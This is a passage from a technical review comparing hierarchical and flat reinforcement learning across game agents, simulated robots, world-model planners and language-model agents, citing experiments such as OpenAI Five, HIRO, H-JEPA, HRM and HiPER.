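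DeepMind also built game-playing agents with some hierarchy in the same period. *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018) describes agents trained to play Capture the Flag in a version of the shooting game Quake III Arena. Two teams try to carry each other's flag back to their own base. Each game took place on a new map, and the agents saw only the pixels on the screen and the points they scored. In a tournament, teams of two agents captured an average of 16 more flags per game than teams of two experienced human players.

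Each agent contained two recurrent networks, which have a memory. The fast network updated at every step. The slow one updated every 5 to 19 steps and predicted how the fast network's internal description of the game would change between its updates. Training penalised the fast network for departing from this prediction, which encouraged consistent behaviour unless new observations gave a reason to change. This is a mild form of hierarchy, because the slow network did not set subgoals or choose skills. It also updated at least once every 1.3 seconds, as the agent took 15 actions per second, while a trip to the enemy's base and back takes much longer.

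Still, only agents with the slow network learned to wait in the enemy's base for the flag to reappear, a tactic that people also use. Using more than two levels changed little.

The agents' rewards may have mattered more. When Jaderberg and colleagues rewarded a simpler agent only for the final result, it learned nothing. Their full method trained 30 agents together, each with its own rewards for 13 kinds of event, such as picking up the flag. Weaker agents periodically copied the policy and rewards of stronger ones, with small random changes to the rewards. Agents that started with a high reward for picking up the flag later put more weight on stopping opponents. People had defined the events, but training determined how much each was worth, which is closer to discovering subgoals than anything the slow network did.

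These agents also developed internal categories that nobody had taught them. For example, one neuron was active only when the agent's teammate held the flag. This information was spread over many neurons early in training and became concentrated in one only after about 200,000 games. Researchers later found human chess concepts inside AlphaZero, DeepMind's board-game program, which had also learned without human examples.

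A more elaborate hierarchy appears in Liu, Lever and colleagues (2021), in *From Motor Control to Team Play in Simulated Humanoid Football*. Their players had simulated human bodies with 56 controllable joint movements and chose a target for each one every 30 milliseconds. Training had three stages:

1. The players imitated recordings of human movement. From this, the researchers produced a motor module that turns a compact "motor intention" into commands for all 56 joints.
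2. The players practised drills such as dribbling and shooting, still using the motor module. The researchers compressed the results into reusable skills.
3. The players learned two-against-two football by playing one another. They kept the motor module, while the drill skills only guided their exploration, so they could depart from these skills when something else worked better.

The players learned to get up after falls, dribble around opponents and eventually pass and move into space for a teammate. They coordinated movements lasting milliseconds with team play lasting tens of seconds. Liu and colleagues trained them in separate stages because a single reward for scoring goals makes it hard to explore and to assign credit, but they warn that a badly chosen division can harm performance. They used the skills more loosely in the third stage to reduce that risk.

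The football players in this system had to learn to control their own bodies, starting with how to stand up and run. OpenAI Five largely avoided this problem because Dota 2's designers had already built the lowest level of skill into the game's commands. The agent can order a hero to attack a particular enemy, and the game moves the hero's arms and legs. OpenAI Five's success is therefore weak evidence against Russell's worry about robots that can only send currents to their motors. The football players do not resolve that worry either, because people chose how to divide their skills into levels and supplied the movements to imitate.

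### Diamonds in Minecraft

Getting a diamond in Minecraft requires a long series of dependent steps. A player usually cuts wood, makes a wooden pickaxe to mine stone, a stone pickaxe to mine iron, and an iron pickaxe to mine the diamond. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023; published in *Nature* in 2025) introduced DreamerV3, the first algorithm to do this from scratch, without human games to learn from. DreamerV3 has no options or manager. It learns a world model and improves its policy by practising on sequences that the model predicts. The same settings worked on more than 150 other tasks, so the result did not depend on tuning the algorithm for Minecraft.

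The environment did give the agent some help with long tasks. In each game, the agent received a reward the first time it obtained each of 12 items on the way to a diamond, such as a log or a stone pickaxe. It could craft an item with a single action, and blocks broke faster than usual, so it did not have to hold down one button for hundreds of steps. The agent had to learn on its own how to get from one item to the next, but the rewards marked the stages, much as the rewards for towers did in Dota 2.

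DreamerV3 was also unreliable. *TransDreamerV3* (2025) notes that DreamerV3 collects diamonds only occasionally and suggests poor long-term memory as a possible cause. DreamerV3's successor, Dreamer 4, went back to human data and explicit stages. According to *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025), it learns from recordings of human play, and a sequence of prompts guides it through intermediate tasks. It makes a stone pickaxe in over 90% of games and an iron pickaxe in 29%, but gets a diamond in only 0.7%. The two systems faced different versions of the problem, so their results do not show whether the prompts helped. The results suggest, though, that the last steps of a long task can remain difficult even when an agent handles the early ones well.

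### Why success in games may not carry over

The most obvious difference between these games and ordinary life is the amount of practice. In June 2018, OpenAI Five was playing 180 years of Dota 2 per day. At that rate, its 180 days of training would give it about 32,000 years of play. A professional who plays eight hours a day for ten years gets a little over three years, or about one ten-thousandth as much. The agent also made poor use of its experience. When Berner and colleagues had it learn from each piece of data two or three times instead of once, training took about twice as long. Using each piece eight times could prevent the agent from becoming competent.

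Such practice is possible only in a fast simulator that can restart after every mistake. The traveller who booked the wrong date made tens of thousands of movements before discovering the error, about as many as the decisions OpenAI Five makes in one game. But OpenAI Five could play millions of games to learn, which is far more practice than anyone could get by taking real flights. A simulated airport would help only if it reproduced the ways real trips go wrong.

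Games also have clear rewards. Anyone can see who won, and experienced players agree that losing a tower is bad. Of the agents here, only the reduced version of OpenAI Five learned to play a long game reasonably well from the result alone, and it remained far below the champions. AlphaStar had human games to imitate and extra rewards for following human build orders. Useful intermediate rewards are harder to write down for running a business or doing research, where people may disagree for years about whether a step was progress.

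Finally, none of these agents kept learning while it played people. Two professional game testers played Capture the Flag against a fixed pair of DeepMind's agents on one complicated map. Within six hours of practice, the testers had worked out a new high-level strategy and won consistently by mapping the agents' usual routes and avoiding them. The agents had needed hundreds of thousands of games to develop their own strategy. On maps that changed every game, the testers won only 25% of the time. People later found exploitable flaws in superhuman Go programs as well.

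The main argument for hierarchy is that it saves experience and computation, and these projects had huge amounts of both. Their success is strong evidence that an agent can act well over thousands of steps without built-in hierarchy. It is much weaker evidence about tasks where an agent gets only a few attempts, because good subgoals and reusable concepts should help most in those tasks.

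## Experiments comparing hierarchical and flat learners

OpenAI Five is evidence that a flat agent can master a long game, but not that it learned as efficiently as a hierarchical agent would have. To compare their efficiency, researchers have to train both kinds of learner on the same task and keep everything else as similar as possible. Most of these experiments use simulated robots, which act many times per second and so face long horizons even in simple tasks. The hierarchical learners often perform better, but for different reasons in different experiments, and sometimes a flat learner can get the same benefit another way.

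### Hierarchy as a way to explore

In *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?*, Nachum, Tang and colleagues (2019) compared hierarchical and flat agents on four tasks for a simulated four-legged robot: walking to the end of a U-shaped corridor, pushing an obstacle aside to reach a target, and pushing a small block to a target with and without a maze in the way. The best hierarchical method, HIRO, has two levels. Every ten steps, the upper level picks a place for the robot to go. The lower level controls the joints and earns more reward the closer the robot gets to that place. The flat agents used the same learning algorithm and network settings. After ten million steps, HIRO performed well, while the flat agents had made almost no progress.

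Such a gap has two broad explanations. A hierarchy may make learning easier, because the upper level makes fewer decisions and chooses between places instead of joint movements. Or it may help the robot explore, because the robot keeps heading somewhere for a while instead of moving randomly at each step. For example, a robot that picks a new random direction at every step will typically be about √1,000, or 32, steps from its starting point after 1,000 steps. If it keeps each direction for ten steps, it makes 100 moves of length ten and typically ends up 10 × √100 = 100 steps away.

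To separate these explanations, Nachum and colleagues trained an ordinary flat agent alongside HIRO, taking 30% of the flat agent's training data from HIRO's experience and the rest from its own. This agent did about as well as HIRO on three tasks and slightly worse in the corridor, provided it added up three steps of reward before relying on an estimate of the rest. A flat agent that added up rewards in the same way but learned only from its own experience still made almost no progress. So the flat agent had failed mainly because it lacked good experience, rather than because of how it learned from that experience.

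The researchers then tested two flat methods for getting good experience. The first trained two agents, one to collect reward and the other to reach randomly chosen places, and switched between them at random. The second trained five agents to collect reward and let a randomly chosen one act for a while before switching. With as much experience as HIRO, each method matched it on three of the four tasks. Switching after several steps usually worked better than switching at every step, as the explanation based on persistence predicts.

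These results are evidence against the claim that such tasks require hierarchical control, but the flat methods still used ideas from hierarchical ones. An agent that practises reaching random places is pursuing subgoals, although no upper level chooses them to suit the task. The researchers had also defined subgoals as positions on the floor rather than arrangements of joints, so the agents did not have to discover the concept of a place. Both HIRO and the flat alternatives did worse when their different policies shared one network, so separate networks helped even without a hierarchy.

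Nachum and colleagues found the same pattern in earlier work. In 2008, Jong, Hester and Stone identified exploration as a key benefit of options in grid worlds, and traced most of the remaining benefit to reusing stored experience, which flat agents can also do. Neither finding covers every possible benefit. In particular, Nachum and colleagues did not test whether skills learned on one task speed up learning on another, which should make the effort of discovering options worthwhile.

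### More data without exploration

In offline RL, an agent learns from a fixed set of recordings and never explores, so any advantage of hierarchy must come from something other than better exploration. Park and colleagues, who ran the combination-lock experiment, also tested whether flat offline learners could solve much harder tasks if they had more data. A robot arm had to rearrange eight cubes or solve button puzzles of two sizes, and a simulated human body had to navigate a giant maze. The recordings contained random but competent behaviour, such as picking up one cube after another, from which the agent had to learn to reach any goal it was given.

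Four standard flat methods (three kinds of RL and one kind of imitation) learned from recordings of one billion steps instead of the usual one million. The agents also received exact positions instead of camera images, which made the problem easier than a real one. Even so, none of the methods could solve all four tasks. Every method failed completely on the task with eight cubes, and on the other tasks their success rates often levelled off far below 100%.

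Further tests gave little support to other explanations for this failure. The recordings were probably good enough, because the same methods solved versions with fewer objects using recordings made in the same way. Networks up to 35 times larger, with 591 million parameters and eight days of training, did better on some tasks but did not master them. Nine other sets of changes, including different architectures and learning rates, did not fix the problem either.

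Park and colleagues blame the long horizon, for two reasons. The first is that errors build up in value estimates, which they had measured on the combination lock. The one-step learner matched its training targets about as well as the 64-step learner, but its values were much further from the truth, and the errors grew with distance from the goal. A learner can therefore appear to be training well when its values are badly wrong.

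The other reason is that the policy can be too complicated to learn, even if the values are perfect. A flat policy has to give the right next movement for every combination of current situation and distant goal. In a large maze, the right first step towards a far corner depends on the layout of the whole maze, while the right step towards the next junction depends only on the walls nearby. A hierarchical policy splits the task into two easier problems, choosing a nearby state to aim for and working out how to get there.

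Their own method, SHARSA, addresses both causes. It works as follows:

1. An upper-level network, trained to imitate the recordings, looks at the current state and the goal and proposes several states that the agent could plausibly reach a fixed number of steps later.
2. A value network scores each proposal by how quickly it should lead to the goal. It learns from whole stretches of many steps, so errors have fewer chances to build up.
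3. The agent takes the proposal with the best score as its subgoal, and a lower-level network, also trained by imitation, chooses an action that leads there.

A variant called double SHARSA also proposes and scores several candidates at the lower level.

The most informative comparisons change only one thing. Adding up rewards over many steps before using a value estimate greatly improved one flat RL method on many of the tasks, with the same network size and training objective. Adding an upper level to the imitation learner helped on a different set of tasks. On the task with eight cubes, it was hard to succeed even once without a hierarchical policy. Only SHARSA or its double variant made real progress on all four tasks, though it did not master them all, and more data did not always improve its success rate.

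The imitation result doesn't depend on exploration or value estimates, so it is evidence that hierarchy can make a policy easier to learn. Nachum and colleagues did not find this benefit on their tasks. A flat agent succeeded on those tasks when it learned from HIRO's experience, which suggests they may have been simple enough for a flat policy to fit.

The experiment is good evidence that more data alone isn't enough for these methods, but weaker evidence about scaling in general. OpenAI Five could keep testing its estimates by playing new games, while an offline learner can't find out what would have happened if it had acted differently. Park and colleagues also left out methods that learn a world model and plan with it.

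### How H-JEPA stacks world models

In *H-JEPA*, Zhang, Terver and colleagues (2026), including LeCun, built a working version of the hierarchical design LeCun had proposed in 2022. He proposed it because detailed predictions become unreliable over long plans.

The lowest level turns each camera image into a list of numbers and predicts the list five steps later, given the actions in between. The next level converts every other list into a new one and condenses the ten actions in between into a "macro-action" of four numbers. Each further level does the same with the level below it, so single predictions at the four levels cover 5, 10, 20 and 40 steps. All the levels train together on recordings, without rewards.

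The agent plans from an image of the goal. Suppose it has three levels. The top level searches for macro-actions whose predicted result is closest to its own description of the goal. The first state it predicts along the way, 20 steps ahead, becomes the middle level's subgoal. The middle level searches for a way to reach that state, and its first predicted state, 10 steps ahead, becomes the bottom level's subgoal. The bottom level searches for movements that reach that subgoal. The agent makes them, looks at the new image and plans again.

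The flat baseline is LeWM, a single-level world model with the same design as H-JEPA's bottom level. Zhang and colleagues tested each model on 50 tasks per environment, with three training runs for each number of levels:

| Environment | Flat | 2 levels | 3 levels | 4 levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AntMaze: a four-legged robot crosses a maze | 18% | 39% | 73% | 63% |
| FourRoom: a dot moves between rooms | 41% | 81% | 96% | 80% |
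| Cube: an arm picks up and places a cube | 32% | 47% | 60% | 55% |
| Push-T: a disc pushes a T-shaped block | 40% | 45% | 17% | 1% |

The researchers trained all the models in an environment on the same recordings and gave each the same limit on planning computation. They chose the number of candidate plans that worked best within that limit. On every task except Push-T, each extra level up to the third increased success and reduced planning computation, so the flat model did not do worse simply because it had too little computation for search.

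However, the researchers did not match training computation across depths. A deeper model has more networks to train but gets fewer updates, because it needs longer clips and each recording contains fewer of them, so it is unclear which models this favours. Short recordings are a likely reason for the poor results on Push-T, where the three-level model had 58% as many training clips as the flat one and the four-level model had only 14%.

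### What the upper levels learn to ignore

Each level of H-JEPA has its own timescale and its own way of describing a situation. In AntMaze, the robot's position is easy to recover from the higher levels' descriptions, but its leg positions become harder to recover. Legs swing too quickly to predict far ahead, so training favours leaving out their positions. The higher levels thus learn something like the concept of a place, which Nachum and colleagues had to supply by hand.

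This kind of description gives the planner a better measure of progress. In the bottom level's description, nearly all locations far from the goal are about equally distant from it, so the distance barely changes as the planner gets closer. At higher levels, distance rises smoothly along the corridors. To measure how much this helps, Zhang and colleagues kept a flat planner and its predictions unchanged but calculated the distance to the goal using an upper level's description. In FourRoom, this raised the success rate of a flat planner using the three-level model's bottom level from 43% to 71%, while the full hierarchy reached 96%. In AntMaze, the best such planner using the three-level model reached 22% and the full hierarchy reached 73%, so better descriptions without planning through subgoals explain little of the gain there.

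They also compared H-JEPA with the method from *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026), which plans at several timescales but uses the same description at all of them. This method beat the flat baseline in all four environments. H-JEPA did about as well as this method in FourRoom and Push-T, somewhat better with the cube, and nearly twice as well in AntMaze with three levels. Subgoals therefore helped on their own, and helped more in some environments when the upper level could also ignore details. Dietterich found something similar with MAXQ, although a person had chosen which details to ignore.

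The upper levels do not always learn such concepts. In Cube and Push-T, all the important parts of the scene change at similar speeds, and the upper levels kept nearly everything. With real robot videos, the model at first recorded the background, which was easy to predict because it stayed the same throughout a clip, and lost track of the robot arm. Plans became useful only after the researchers also trained the model to infer the action taken between two successive states. Losing track of the arm is a practical case of the information loss that Nidadala and Guthi analysed.

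The recordings also have to suit the hierarchy. When Zhang and colleagues trained models on recordings of an AntMaze robot that changed direction at random every ten steps, a two-level model succeeded 11% of the time and a flat one 18%. With recordings of short, purposeful trips, the two-level model succeeded 21% of the time and the flat one 11%. With both kinds together, the rates were 54% and 19%. The two-level model did best, at 67%, when its bottom level was trained on random wandering and its upper level on purposeful trips. Swapping the two kinds of recording reduced this to 2%. Someone has to provide the purposeful trips, or the agent has to make them before it has learned the hierarchy.

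### How much the planner matters

A difference in performance between world models can also reflect how well the planner uses them. In *WARP-JEPA*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) retrained H-JEPA with its official settings, then replaced its planner without changing the models. The original planner starts with random action sequences and repeatedly adjusts them to bring the predicted result closer to the goal. The new one uses networks trained, partly by imitating the recordings, to propose good plans straight away, then uses the world model to select the most promising proposal.

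| Success in AntMaze | 2 levels | 3 levels | 4 levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original H-JEPA experiment | 39% | 73% | 63% |
| Retrained models, original planner | 45% | 59% | 62% |
| Same retrained models, new planner | 79% | 81% | 84% |

Depth mattered much less with the new planner. Two levels did about as well as three, and slightly better than the three-level model in the original experiment. The retrained three-level model fell well short of the original 73%, so the exact size of that gain is uncertain. Li and colleagues tested models with two to four levels but no flat ones, so a better planner might also raise the flat baseline's 18%. On long tasks, the new planner was 10 to 19 times faster.

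With a two-level model on Push-T, the original planner searched well enough to find plans whose predicted results were about 13 times closer to the goal, as measured by the model, than those of an expert's actions. Yet it succeeded on only 42% of tasks. The new planner's predicted results were over four times farther from the goal than the original planner's, but it succeeded on 48% of tasks, a difference that could be due to chance. A planner that searches hard enough will find plans that only look good because of the model's errors, as well as plans that work. In a hierarchy, a bad subgoal from the top level also misdirects every level below.

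On Push-T, the new planner raised the two-level model's success rate from 41% to as much as 65%, but with four levels, neither planner got above about 1%. Li and colleagues attribute this to the top level's 40-step predictions being too coarse to capture how the disc touches and pushes the block. Both this and the shortage of training clips could contribute, but either way, a fixed timescale that suits one task can work badly for another.

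### Choosing reachable subgoals

*Hierarchical World Models with Implicit Dynamics* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents ID-WM, which is designed to make it harder for a planner to choose impossible subgoals. Its upper level is a diffusion model, which turns random noise into realistic outputs. Given the current state, it turns different noise into different states that the agent could reach within 25 steps. The planner searches for noise that produces a chain of five such states leading to the goal, with a penalty for extreme noise values that might cause the diffusion model to make errors. A lower-level world model then searches for the actions to get from each state to the next.

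Zhou and colleagues compared ID-WM with a single-level world model on a maze, a room divided by a wall, and four versions of Push-T. They report that ID-WM raised the average success rate by 135% in relative terms, from about 41% to 96%. Nearly all of the gain came from Push-T, where the single-level model succeeded only 10% to 21% of the time, depending on the version, and ID-WM succeeded 77% to 100% of the time. The single-level model already succeeded 97% of the time in the maze and 88% in the divided room.

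The competing method with the highest average score, 69%, was also flat and learned by imitating recorded behaviour. It scored perfectly on three of the six tests, including both versions of Push-T with a fixed goal, but fell to 21% and 15% when the goal was random. Two other hierarchical methods averaged 52% and 31%. So hierarchy alone did not guarantee good results, and ID-WM's main advantage over imitation was in reaching unfamiliar goals.

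A smaller test isolates the effect of hierarchy better. The agents saw only images, and ID-WM used the flat planner's own world model, DINO-WM, as its lower level:

| Goal in image-based Push-T | Flat (DINO-WM) | *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* | ID-WM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 steps away | 84% | 96% | 90% |
| 50 steps away | 16% | 46% | 60% |
| 75 steps away | 0% | 14% | 50% |
| Random | 0% | 2% | 26% |

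The hierarchy helped a great deal when the goal was far away but little when it was close, as we would expect if it helps by shortening the search and limiting the build-up of errors. ID-WM's search takes longer than using a reactive policy, and it still gets harder as the number of details in a state grows. The tasks are also short compared with a journey or even a game of Dota 2.

In both H-JEPA and ID-WM, people chose the number of levels and how far ahead each one looks, while training determined what the levels represent. Their success supports building in a procedure for planning at several timescales, and it shows that people don't have to supply the subgoals. Neither experiment greatly increased model size and data together, so the results don't show whether a much larger flat model would perform as well.

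### Credit for the wrong component

Without a fair flat baseline, researchers can easily credit hierarchy for gains that come from something else. In *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (2025), Guan Wang and colleagues at Sapient introduced a puzzle-solving network with a slow "planner" module and a fast "worker" module, which take turns updating a shared internal state. The brain's different timescales inspired the design. With only 27 million parameters, the network scored 41% on public puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, a test of working out rules from a few examples, and Wang and colleagues credited the architecture.

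ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, checked the claim. Its August 2025 report, *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*, gave HRM's score as 32% on hidden puzzles, which it called impressive for such a small model, and 2% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. The researchers also replaced HRM's two modules with a transformer of the same size, the standard kind of network used in language models. They kept the rest of the system unchanged and did not tune the transformer, yet it scored within about five percentage points of the original. The two-module network used more computation, which may explain some of that gap.

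Three other parts of the system mattered more:

- The network repeatedly fed its answer back into itself and revised it. One round of revision raised the score by 13 points, and allowing up to eight passes instead of one doubled it. Most of this benefit came from revising during training. A network trained with up to 16 passes scored over 15 points higher even when it had only one pass to answer.
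- The network trained on the worked examples that came with the test puzzles, though not on the answers it would have to give. When it trained on those examples alone, without 560 other puzzles, it still scored 31%.
- The training data included many rotated, flipped and recoloured copies of each puzzle. The original system used 1,000 copies per puzzle, but 300 worked almost as well.

The network also received a code identifying each puzzle and could solve only puzzles whose codes had appeared in training. It therefore learned particular rules from their examples during training, not a general ability to work out a new rule on sight. *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (2026) cites two 2025 papers for the conclusion that the separate modules were not the main source of the network's performance.

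The ablation strongly suggests that this two-level design contributed little to these scores. It provides only weak evidence about hierarchy in long tasks, because an ARC puzzle needs just one finished grid and the network never had to carry out a plan in a changing environment.

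## Teaching language models to act through subgoals

Language models are pretrained on text full of human plans, but RL usually trains them as flat agents. Several groups have tried adding subgoals to RL. Their experiments help show whether language models already learn a hierarchy in pretraining, and whether building in an explicit one improves on it.

### Why ordinary RL is flat

A language model explores by choosing tokens partly at random, and this randomness is the only reason two attempts at the same maths problem differ. The model usually gets a single reward for each attempt, when a program checks the finished answer.

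Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used training method, has the model attempt the same problem several times. Each attempt's advantage is its reward minus the group's average. If two of eight attempts are right, the average is 0.25, so the right answers have an advantage of 0.75 and the wrong ones −0.25. Training makes every token in the right answers more likely and every token in the wrong ones less likely. If all eight attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

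A model that chooses one token at a time can still explore different strategies. If it writes "try induction" instead of "try a small case", those few tokens can change the next thousand. Flat training could therefore improve a model's strategies as well as its individual steps.

### What ordinary RL teaches a model about strategy

In *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) looked for this improvement in eight models, some of which could also read images. They divided each model's tokens into planning and execution. To find planning phrases automatically, they took strings of three to five words from successful solutions, grouped those with similar meanings, and kept the 20% of groups that appeared in the most solutions. "Let's try a different approach" is a typical planning phrase. All other tokens, such as those in arithmetic,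 counted as execution.

Training often went through two overlapping phases. At first, the models quickly became more certain of their execution tokens as they learned to carry out steps reliably. Later, they used a wider variety of planning phrases, and their solutions became longer and more accurate. The first phase was short or absent in stronger models. Wang and colleagues also had GPT-4o sort the models' failures by cause, and planning errors fell more than other errors.

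They conclude that RL rediscovers a hierarchy that the models inherited from human solutions. Their results fit this, but a common phrase is a crude sign of a plan, because a model can write "let's try a different approach" without having a subgoal, let alone sticking to it.

The researchers also changed GRPO to favour planning. Their method, HICRA, raises each planning token's advantage by a fifth of its absolute value, so 0.5 becomes 0.6 and −0.5 becomes −0.4. On AIME 2024, a difficult maths contest, HICRA beat GRPO by 2.5 to 6.1 points with four versions of Qwen, a family of open models. But with Llama-3.1-8B, it scored within about two points of GRPO on each of six tests.

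All of these models could solve at least a few contest problems before RL, so GRPO had some successes to reinforce. GRPO works much less well when a model almost never succeeds by chance.

### Steering a model from the inside

*Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues, 2025) introduces tasks of this kind. In one, an agent on a seven-by-seven grid must step on coloured squares in a particular order, and a wrong colour ends the attempt. The researchers started with recordings of expert agents visiting six colours in fixed pairs. Each pair is a subgoal, so each recording contains three. The test requires six subgoals, and none of the five transitions between them occurs in the recordings. The agent gets a reward only if it completes the whole sequence. In a similar task, a simulated four-legged robot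 must control its eight joints to reach four colours in order.

The method, called internal RL, has three stages:

1. A base network learns to predict the experts' next action. The recordings contain no rewards and no labels for subgoals.
2. The researchers freeze the base network and train another network, the metacontroller, to improve its predictions by altering its internal activity. The metacontroller can see the whole recording, including the future. It produces a code of eight numbers that determines how to steer the base network, and a learned switch decides at each step whether to keep the current code or replace it.
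3. A new policy, which sees only the past, takes over the choice of codes and learns by RL. Everything else stays fixed, and each code remains active until the switch replaces it.

Each code works much like an option, with the switch as its termination condition. The switch learned to change codes almost exactly when the experts moved to a new subgoal, although nobody had labeled those moments.

Internal RL learned both tasks, while GRPO, applied to the same pretrained base network, learned neither within a million attempts. When the base network chose its actions one at a time, it completed the sequence only about once in a million tries, so GRPO had almost no successes to learn from.

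Better exploration was only part of the benefit. A version that picked a new code at every step also succeeded fairly often at first, but it did not improve with training because it made too many decisions for training to identify which ones had led to the reward. In the robot experiments by Nachum and colleagues, by contrast, better exploration explained nearly all of the advantage of hierarchy.

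There is also good evidence that the base network had learned subgoals just by predicting actions. In the grid task, a simple classifier could identify the expert's current subgoal from the network's internal activity about 50% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing among the four subgoals. When Kobayashi and colleagues instead trained the base network and the metacontroller together from the start, the metacontroller usually switched only once, at the beginning of each recording, and RL then failed.

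However, the experts were pursuing those subgoals, so the network recovered a hierarchy already in its data. The codes were also far from perfect. Activating a "go to blue" code partway through an attempt raised the robot's success at reaching blue only from 23% to 36%.

GRPO's failure here is weak evidence that it would fail in a language model. The base networks had only six to eight layers, and their only actions were movements. They could not write "blue next, then red", so they could not change a whole plan by changing a few tokens.

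Kobayashi and colleagues urge caution because their tasks were highly controlled, and they leave larger models to future work. Related attempts with language models have had mixed results. *OLLM* (2026) reports that adding internal options to a language model made it more accurate at maths, but the paper does not yet train a policy over those options with RL. According to *Latent-GRPO* (2026), an earlier method for RL on internal signals struggled to beat ordinary RL on tokens, and its training collapsed when researchers made it explore more.

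### Getting a model to write its subgoals

A language model can write subgoals in words, so they do not have to be hidden codes. In *SCOPE*, Lu, Seshadri and Suleman (2025) had a language model write a program that divides recordings of a text-based crafting game into subgoals. They used the results to train a small planner, which succeeded 56% of the time and took three seconds per game. An agent that consulted GPT-3.5 throughout the game succeeded 52% of the time and took 164 seconds. The language model's subgoals were evidently good enough to be a useful starting point for training a much smaller agent.

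In *HiPER*, Peng, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a single language model to choose its own subgoals as it acts. At every turn, the model writes the word KEEP or SWITCH, its current subgoal, and an action. If the task is to clean a cup and put it in a cabinet, the model might write "find a cup", keep that subgoal for several turns while it searches, and then switch to "clean the cup".

HiPER gives each kind of decision its own credit:

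- It judges a subgoal by the reward the agent collects before the next switch, plus an estimate of the reward after that, much as in the option value equation.
- It judges an action by whether it improved the agent's prospects under the current subgoal. This calculation stops at the next switch, where the estimate for the upper level takes over.
- It judges a switch by comparing the expected reward from choosing a new subgoal with the expected reward from continuing.

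Suppose the expected reward is 0.8 if the agent chooses a new subgoal and 0.5 if it keeps its current one, and the agent switches with a probability of 0.4. If it switches, that decision gets a credit of (1 − 0.4) × 0.3 = 0.18. If it doesn't, that decision gets (0 − 0.4) × 0.3 = −0.12. Either way, training makes the agent more likely to switch in that situation, because switching has the higher expected reward.

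*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) describes ArCHer, an earlier method that also divided credit between levels. ArCHer's levels were whole messages and the tokens within them, while HiPER's upper level can span many turns.

Peng and colleagues tested HiPER on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in text, and WebShop, a simulated online shop. They compared it with PPO (the method behind OpenAI Five), GRPO, and GiGPO, a flat method that also compares actions taken from the same situation in different attempts. They used versions of Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters:

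| Success rate | ALFWorld, 1.5B | ALFWorld, 7B | WebShop, 1.5B | WebShop, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No RL | 8.3% | 14.1% | 5.5% | 19.5% |
| PPO | 68.2% | 82.8% | 51.5% | 68.7% |
| GRPO | 71.1% | 85.4% | 56.8% | 66.1% |
| GiGPO | 86.7% | 90.8% | 67.4% | 75.2% |
| HiPER | 95.3% | 97.4% | 71.4% | 83.3% |

HiPER also learned faster. With the larger model, it passed 80% on ALFWorld after about 50 rounds of training, while PPO and GRPO took about 140. Its advantage in success rate was especially large on tasks that require finding and placing two objects, where the larger model succeeded 95.5% of the time with HiPER and 79.2% with GiGPO.

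These comparisons combine two changes, because HiPER's model writes subgoals and the others do not. Peng and colleagues separated them by giving the flat methods the same instructions to write subgoals, using the smaller model on ALFWorld:

| Training | Ordinary format | Subgoal format |
|---|---|---|
| No RL | 8.3% | 2.9% |
| PPO | 68.2% | 81.3% |
| GRPO | 71.1% | 69.8% |
| GiGPO | 86.7% | 91.1% |
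| HiPER | — | 95.3% |

HiPER's learning rule extends PPO, so PPO is the fairest comparison. HiPER scores 27 points higher than ordinary PPO. The format accounts for 13 of those points and the separate credit for about 14. HiPER leads GiGPO by only four points when both use the same format. That gap could be due to chance, since each method had three training runs, and GiGPO did slightly better on the tasks with two objects.

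Before RL, the format made the model worse. A likely reason, given in *HIPIF* (2026), is that an untrained model struggles to propose good subgoals, decide when to switch between them and choose actions all at once. PPO with this format still treats every turn as a single flat decision, so its 13-point gain shows that a flat learner can benefit just from writing down its subgoals.

Other methods do about as well by improving how they assign credit to individual steps. *Learning from Environmental Feedback* (2026) reports 95.3% on ALFWorld with the smaller model, the same as HiPER, and 96.0% with the larger one. *Depth Before Breadth* (2026), which combines finer credit assignment with a training curriculum, reports 90.1% on ALFWorld with the smaller model and 96.1% with the larger one. On WebShop, it reaches 80.2% with the smaller model, well above HiPER's 71.4%. These results come from separate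 experiments, so small differences mean little. Still, an explicit hierarchy seems to be only one of several good ways to improve credit assignment on these tasks.

### Subgoals that end too soon or too late

A model can write a subgoal at every turn without sticking to any of them. Mohajer Hamidi, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Stable Temporal Abstraction for Language Model Agents*, found this problem when they trained HiPER on Qwen3-0.6B, a smaller model. By the end of training on ALFWorld, the agent dropped a subgoal after a single turn on 55% of turns, and its subgoals lasted 1.7 turns on average. At other times it kept a subgoal too long, for eight turns or more.

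Their method, STAC, subtracts a small penalty from the credit for switching subgoals after only one turn, and from the credit for keeping a subgoal that has already lasted eight turns. The penalty is 0.1, while the credit for switching typically varies by about 1. They chose eight because the agent has 50 turns and successful attempts at ALFWorld used about 5.6 subgoals, or about nine turns per subgoal.

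An older approach to options, the deliberation cost in *When Waiting is not an Option*, discouraged switching but not staying too long. Mohajer Hamidi and colleagues tested each penalty alone to see whether STAC needed both:

| Penalty (ALFWorld, Qwen3-0.6B) | Turns that drop a subgoal too soon | Turns that keep one too long | Average length in turns | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (HiPER) | 55% | 15% | 1.7 | 83% |
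| On dropping too soon | 9% | 19% | 4.7 | 89% |
| On keeping too long | 57% | 5% | 1.6 | 84% |
| Both (STAC) | 7% | 10% | 4.0 | 91% |

Dropping subgoals too soon seems to be the main fault, since correcting it brought most of the improvement. Three runs per version are too few to be sure that the second penalty also helps. A stronger penalty of 0.4 reduced both faults further, but success fell to 87.5%, presumably because dropping a subgoal early is sometimes the right choice.

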